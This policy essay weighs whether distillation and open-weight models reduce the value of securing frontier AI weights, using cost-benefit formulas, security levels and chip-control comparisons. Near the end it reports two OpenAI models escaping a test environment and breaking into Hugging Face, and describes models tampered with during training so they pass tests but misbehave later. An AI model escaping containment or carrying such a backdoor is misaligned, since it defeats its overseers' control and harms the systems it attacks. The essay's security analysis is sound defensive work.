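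A skilled follower therefore has less need to steal weights, but it can do more with stolen weights. Its skill raises both *A*, the harm it can do without theft, and *T*, the harm it can do with the stolen model. The benefit of heavy security depends on *T* − *A*, which is not necessarily small for a company that is very good at distillation and research.

### The public record on weight theft

No government or developer has publicly confirmed that a foreign state or criminal group broke into a leading American company and copied a frontier model's weights. The closest cases are leaks. In 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about leaked models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had already given copies to researchers and Mistral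 to early customers, so neither leak required a break-in at the developer.

Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to the companies' weights, and for details of the companies' defences. The companies did not immediately respond to questions about the letters. Alper contrasts the many reports of distillation with the few known cases of weight theft.

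American accusers also explain Chinese progress without citing weight theft. Anthropic attributes it to talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of the progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

The lag is some further evidence that no Chinese developer has stolen the best American model and sold access to it. If one had, the gap in public tests should have closed suddenly, and the original developer could probably have recognised the model. Neither seems to have happened. But this evidence cannot rule out a theft by an intelligence service that kept the model for its own use. The service would have good reason to hide the theft, and the victim might not know about it or might prefer not to tell its customers.

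## How far the substitutes weaken the case for weight security

Theft gives a follower more than distillation and independent research do, but preventing it could still cost more than it is worth. Premise 4 of the substitution argument makes this a question of amounts. Heavy security pays for itself if

Δ*p* × (*T* − *A*) > money spent + cost of slower research,

where, as before, Δ*p* is the fall in the probability of theft, *T* the harm a follower could do with the stolen weights, and *A* the harm it could do without them.

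The substitution argument is that *T* − *A* is small, but some people doubt heavy security because they think Δ*p* is small. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, uses "security doomers" for people who think companies cannot keep out sophisticated state attackers, or could do so only by slowing research until the effort was pointless. Either doubt would be enough to defeat the case for heavy security, because the formula multiplies the two quantities. The doubts need different evidence, because better distillation does not make a data centre easier to break into, and a successful break-in would not show that the stolen weights were worth much.

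### Who makes the argument

No author seems to have defended the whole argument in print, from the power of distillation to the conclusion that heavy security achieves little. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, comes closest, but he raises it only as an objection to his own view, asking why anyone should protect weights if a rival can distil the model. He replies that people sometimes overstate the effect of distillation, and that R1 fell short of OpenAI's best models even if it did learn from o1. He also expects some attackers to need the weights themselves, perhaps because their purpose depends heavily on the quality of the base model. His best reply is that whether a particular model's weights are worth protecting is a separate question from whether anyone should develop the means to protect weights. He thinks some weights will always need protection, such as those of a model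 trained on very sensitive data.

*The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, a late 2024 essay in Just Security, comes close to this argument, though its subject is open models. It appeared after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used one of Meta's open models. The essay questions whether closed models are as secure as their defenders claim, because Chinese companies can distil them. It concludes that the United States should support open models, but does not suggest that developers of closed models should protect them less.

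*DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* concedes more, accepting that a competitive Chinese industry makes security "somewhat less appealing" and political support for it harder to win. It still argues for strong security before anyone builds AI far beyond human ability. Its main claim reverses the substitution argument, in which China's ability to build good models itself makes theft less important. If AI becomes transformative soon, it argues, China will probably steal the leading American models anyway, so the quality of China's own models matters less.

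Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, rejects the argument. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that distillation cannot take a whole model, and that frontier weights are widely considered the most important intellectual property for AI companies to protect. She worried that focusing too narrowly on distillation would distract from other threats. The four sources disagree less than their titles suggest, since none describes the substitutes as worthless or as a complete replacement for theft.

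### What a theft adds

Suppose a follower trails the leader by four months and releases its own models as soon as they are ready, while the leader gains 15 ECI points a year. Stealing the leader's model on the day of its release gains the follower at most four months, or 5 points. Stealing it three months before release gains seven months, or about 9 points. If the follower only uses the copy and never improves it, either gain ends once the follower would have had an equally good model of its own.

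The gain can last if the stolen model speeds up research. If it doubled the thief's research speed for the full seven months, the thief would do fourteen months of research in that time and finish seven months further ahead than it would otherwise have been. This requires enough chips. AI can write code and propose ideas faster than people, but the experiments that test those ideas still have to run. Suppose that half of the thief's research time normally goes on waiting for experiments. A model that halves only the other half gives a research speed of

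1 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 1.33,

and a lasting gain of a little over two months. Running the stolen model also takes chips away from the experiments. If it occupies a fifth of them, the experiments take a quarter longer, and the speed falls to

1 / (0.625 + 0.25) = 1.14.

| Stolen model | Gain on the day of the theft | Gain still left after seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, used unchanged | 4 months (5 points) | None |
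| Model three months before release, used unchanged | 7 months (9 points) | None |
| The same, doubling all research | 7 months (9 points) | 7 months |
| The same, with half the time spent waiting for experiments | 7 months (9 points) | 2.3 months |
| The same, with a fifth of the chips needed to run the model | 7 months (9 points) | 1 month |

A shortage of chips can therefore remove most of the lasting benefit. Chinese developers are short of chips, so the last two rows are probably closer to their position than the third. But a government that had stolen an important model could concentrate chips on it. Brundage similarly argues that DeepSeek might quickly receive a larger share of China's computing power now that it is informally the national champion.

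### The price of preventing it

Heavy security slows research. Brundage points out that restricting access to the weights reduces the number of employees who can contribute, and that dividing a company's knowledge into compartments leaves fewer people looking at each problem. Requiring security clearances would exclude many of the foreign researchers that American companies depend on, and staff who find the rules intolerable can leave for a nearby competitor.

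The harm from a slowdown can also be measured in months. Suppose heavy security lowers the probability of one successful theft a year from 50% to 10%. If the thief would have taken a released model, this saves an expected 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 months of the leader's advantage, which a 13% slowdown would cancel out. For a model stolen three months before release, the saving is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 months and the break-even slowdown is 23%. Brundage's example of a slowdown no company could accept is 50%, or six months a year, which is above both break-even points. He thinks most measures would slow a company far less than this, although introducing all of them at once would be very disruptive. The probabilities in this calculation are invented, but it shows that heavy security could lose the leader more time than it saves if the model is already released, and less if it is unreleased, even if it prevented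 theft equally well in both cases.

A company will also weigh this trade-off differently from a government. When Brundage wrote, no leading developer was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its American rivals as well as to China. Much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, and if the public never found out, the company might lose nothing. Companies are therefore likely to spend too little on heavy security, even where the country as a whole would gain from it. For this reason, Brundage wants governments to pay for some of the research and companies to share the results.

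The financial cost is easier to bear. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, which is a lot for one developer. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* cites data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $18 billion on computing for research and development between 2024 and early 2026. But tens of billions is a modest addition to what American operators plan to invest, which *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, puts at hundreds of billions a year, mostly for AI data centres. IAPS adds that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some cannot be added later.

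How much security hinders work also depends on what a facility is for. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes sites that developers could build today to run finished models. The sites would have limited outside connections, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and software that is hard to change. RAND recommends them for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. The model most worth stealing is one still in development, and these sites would be much less useful for it because researchers need to change it constantly.

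### How much depends on timelines

If AI improves at a steady pace for decades, the few months a country gains by stealing a model will hardly affect the long-term balance between it and its rival, because both will have replaced that model many times over. The theft could still do harm in the meantime.

Theft could matter much more if AI soon takes over AI research. Toner told the Senate that the heads of the leading companies expect AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields within two to five years. Wildeford and Bearman argue that a country with the best models could use them to pull further ahead, and that a follower who has closed the gap by any means would enter this feedback loop from a stronger position. Suppose two developers both double their research speed every year, with one always seven months behind the other. At first, the gap equals about six months of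 work at the leader's initial speed. Three years later, the same seven-month lag equals almost four years of work at that initial speed. Removing the lag through theft would then close a much larger gap in capability than it would today.

Short timelines also reduce Δ*p*, because they leave less time to build the defences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* judges that current best practice falls short of SL5 and will probably still do so when AI begins to automate AI research. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development. The essay on DeepSeek's success describes a plausible sequence in which models that make AI research ten times faster might have protection no better than about SL3, and models that outperform top human experts no better than SL4, so China could probably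 steal both. Its author expects the defences to hold only later, when AI systems are helping to improve security.

Theft would thus be most valuable when heavy security was least ready. If research automation is a year away, money for new SL5 facilities will probably come too late to help, and simple measures that a company can take now deserve priority. If it is five or ten years away, the case for heavy spending is probably strongest, because there is time to finish the defences before the most valuable models exist. If it is several decades away, research into cheaper methods makes sense, but most of the construction can wait. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, which expects very capable AI soon, similarly argues that weights become especially important as human-level AI approaches, but that learning to protect them takes years.

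Some people would question whether theft is harmful in such a race. A government that can neither steal nor inspect its rival's best model may assume the worst and race harder, and a leader that expects every new model to be stolen has less reason to rush. But a theft could also leave two countries close together just as the technology became dangerous, and the leader might then cut its safety work for fear of losing. It is unclear which effect would be larger. Supervised access would let a rival check a model without taking it, though the leader would struggle to prove that the model was its best. Doubts about whether theft is harmful do not support the substitution argument, which relies on theft making little difference.

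### Protecting weights while selling outputs

Even perfect protection of the weights would not stop distillation. One could conclude that protecting weights is futile as long as outputs are on sale, or that companies should protect both weights and outputs. CNAS and Toner take the second view, as do Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Its *Threat Model* counts outputs usable for distillation among the critical assets to protect, along with the models themselves.

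The first conclusion would follow only if a distiller got everything a thief would, just as quickly. Suppose a follower trails the leader by four months if it can distil and eight months if it cannot, and that stealing a newly released model would close the gap immediately. Suppose also that the probability of theft is 50% with ordinary security and 10% with heavy security. The table gives the follower's expected lag on the day of release.

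| Access to outputs | Ordinary security | Heavy security | Gain from heavy security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillers can use the API | 2.0 months | 3.6 months | 1.6 months |
| Distillers are shut out | 4.0 months | 7.2 months | 3.2 months |

Heavy security for model weights is worth half as much when distillers can use the API as when they are shut out. People who call such security futile are therefore partly right, but it still has some value. Securing the weights and shutting out distillers complement each other, because each closes a way around the other.

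Restricting the API also makes theft more attractive. A follower that cannot distil would gain eight months from stealing the weights instead of four, so it will probably try harder to get them. If this raised the probability of theft under ordinary security from 50% to 70%, the expected lag with the API restricted would be only 2.4 months, barely more than the original two. Closely guarding outputs might therefore be largely wasted effort for a company with only moderate weight security.

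Companies are unlikely to cut off API access to prevent distillation. Lambert writes on Interconnects that if developers thought distillation was an extreme risk, they would offer their best models only inside their own products. He does not expect any leading company to give up its API soon, because customers see it as a basic part of what these companies sell. In *The distillation panic*, also on Interconnects, he supports measures against people who hack or trick APIs into revealing more than they should, but wants to leave ordinary distillation alone.

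Outsiders can sometimes gain access to even a restricted model through its interface. Fedasiuk reports that hobbyists on the chat service Discord gained access to Anthropic's most restricted model before its public release. A follower without official access may therefore find it easier to steal a login than a file of several terabytes. If so, restrictions raise the value of stealing weights by less than the table suggests. But the developer can revoke a stolen login at any moment, and heavy use would soon attract attention.

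### Criminals, other states and the model itself

For criminals, who cannot train comparable models themselves, *T* − *A* could be larger than for a major Chinese developer. The usual reply is that criminals can use the capable models that Chinese companies give away. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes excitement in Silicon Valley when GLM-5.2 seemed to match Claude Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own. States use such models too. Wildeford and Bearman cite research that found Russian military developers adapting Qwen, DeepSeek and other open-weight models for use in Ukraine, where they run on isolated networks and help process intelligence. Sanctions have made it very hard for Russia to develop frontier models, but it can still download Chinese ones.

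This reply works well for most ordinary uses of AI, and it substantially raises *A* for criminals and weaker states. It works less well for the newest skills, such as turning browser flaws into attacks, where the best American models are still well ahead. Axios reports that leaders of the Five Eyes, the English-speaking intelligence alliance, warned in June 2026 that AI models were only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, so even a short head start could be valuable to criminals. Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI study whether open-weight models already provide the same help as distilled ones. It would also be useful to compare open-weight models with stolen ones.

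The supply of open models may also end. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, including some unreleased ones, but have not announced a final policy. People could keep using the models they have already downloaded. But if China stopped releasing new ones, the best open model would keep falling further behind the frontier, and stolen weights would become more valuable to everyone outside China.

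Considering only marginal risk is also dangerous. Wildeford and Bearman note that several developers decide whether a model is safe to release by asking how much risk it adds to what is already available. A capable Chinese model with weak safeguards can therefore lead an American company to release a riskier model than it otherwise would, which then becomes part of the baseline for the next decision. The substitution argument also compares each leak with what is already available, so even if it is right each time that one more leak adds little, the leaks together can add a great deal.

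Open-weight models do not change the risk that a model will copy itself out of its developer's systems. The closest real event was in July 2026, when, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*, two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Copying terabytes of weights to another company's computers would go considerably further, and hardware limits on outgoing data would make it harder. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to help investigate the attack, so the spread of capable models also helps defenders.

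Security also protects models from tampering. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that an intruder could alter a model during training so that it passes its tests but misbehaves later. Researchers have built such models experimentally. An intruder might tamper with a model intended for the armed forces or the power grid, and the damage would not depend on how good China's own models were. Premise 4 is therefore false as stated, because what theft would add is only part of what security is worth. The formula needs another term for the sabotage that security prevents.

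### Which step the argument affects

Substitutes hardly weaken the case for basic security. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most developers at SL2 or SL3, and SL3 should be enough to stop crime syndicates and insiders. SL3 measures also protect customers' data and the company's plans. Since open-weight models do not give criminals everything a frontier model would, there is a good case for every leading developer to fully reach SL3.

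For the same reason, the threat from criminals is a poor argument for going beyond SL3. That might change if AI made weak attackers much better at hacking, but Banerjee thinks they are very unlikely to improve enough to steal weights, and would worry about states first. The case for SL4 and SL5 therefore depends mainly on the threat from major states, and to a lesser extent on the risks of sabotage and of models that copy themselves. Substitutes weaken that case most for China, which has the best ones and is also the state that most worries American officials.

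Substitutes weaken the case for weight security most for models already on sale. Brundage's aim is to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it, and by that standard cheap substitutes reduce the security a model needs. In late 2024, 400 billion tokens of GPT-4o's output would have cost $4 million. A company that can buy such data has little reason to fund an operation of up to $10 million, the size that SL4 should withstand, to steal a model it can already query, and even less reason to fund one of up to $1 billion. An intelligence service that wants privacy or the model's rarest skills might still pay for the theft, and almost any capable state might pay to steal an unreleased model that greatly accelerates research.

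Heavy security for every model would therefore be hard to justify, but for a few it could be well worth the cost. However, a company has to build its data centres before it knows how valuable the models inside them will be. If adding protection later costs three times as much as including it from the start, including it is cheaper on average when the chance of needing it is more than one in three, even though the money may be wasted. This is the reasoning behind efforts to make SL5 possible without yet requiring it. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a group of about 40 people from across the industry who wanted American developers to have that option within three years. The Institute for Progress divides the work into hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations, and argues that each of its recommendations would be useful on its own.

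SL5 for weights would still leave research methods exposed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Toner lists two thefts that perfect weight security would not have prevented. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology, and in 2026 hackers stole four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Leaks like these increase *A* because they help followers build better models of their own.

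### Chip controls and customer checks

One clear advantage of chip controls over weight security is that they affect every route. A follower needs chips to run a stolen model, to train on distilled answers and to test its own ideas, so a shortage lowers both *T* and *A*. Lambert thinks that restricting chip sales would achieve far more than restricting distillation, partly because getting access to a banned API is much easier than smuggling and installing tens of thousands of chips. The essay on DeepSeek's success predicts that thefts will happen anyway and describes compute as the most important remaining difference between the two countries. It concludes that controls should also cover chips suited to running models, because a thief can skip the large training run.

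But developers can get around chip controls too. Just Security's proposal for sanctions on distillers cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gave the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity in 2025 and China 14%. It also cites an American official's claim that DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest, and describes Chinese developers carrying training data to data centres in Southeast Asia. Chip controls also do little to prevent uses that need little computing. An intelligence service using a stolen model to find one flaw in one important program may need only a few machines.

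Customer checks are far cheaper than SL5. Wildeford and Bearman want providers to verify the identity of anyone who buys access in large volumes, as banks do with their customers. This would make distillation harder and help catch criminals who misuse a model through its API. The main weakness is that many customers do not buy from the developer. CNAS points out that Amazon's cloud service, which sells access to Claude, promises users not to share their prompts and answers with the companies that built the models. Developers may therefore see little of what happens there, and resellers can buy other people's credentials. Even perfect customer checks would not prevent the theft of model weights.

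Weight security and chip controls draw on largely separate resources, because governments enforce the controls while companies pay for most of the protection of their own weights. Cancelling an SL5 facility would not free up money for export inspections. Competition is more likely inside a company, where the same few security engineers may have to choose between detecting distillation and hardening the servers. Toner advises favouring work that helps with both, such as sharing intelligence about attackers and monitoring how customers use the models.
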